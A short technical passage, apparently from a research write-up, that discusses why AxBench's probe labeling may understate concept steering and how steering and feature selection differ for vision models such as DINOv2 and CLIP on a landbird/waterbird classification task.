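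Some of AxBench's results may come from how it labels text. It trained its probe on individual words or parts of words, and labeled all of them as examples of the concept if the text as a whole expressed it. Many of the positive examples therefore had little to do with the concept. Using a single vector that summarizes a whole image avoids this problem, so probes may steer better in images than AxBench's results suggest.

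The steering scores can't be used for a classifier, because fluency and instruction-following don't apply to its labels. DINOv2 on its own has no direct equivalent of prompting, although systems such as SteerViT add one.

Choosing features by their effect on the output works for CLIP, because its text encoder can show which words a feature promotes. Joseph and colleagues base their steerability score on this idea. With DINOv2 and a bird classifier, however, the only output is the type of bird. A search for the direction with the largest effect would find the one that best changes the prediction from landbird to waterbird, and that direction may have nothing to do with the background.
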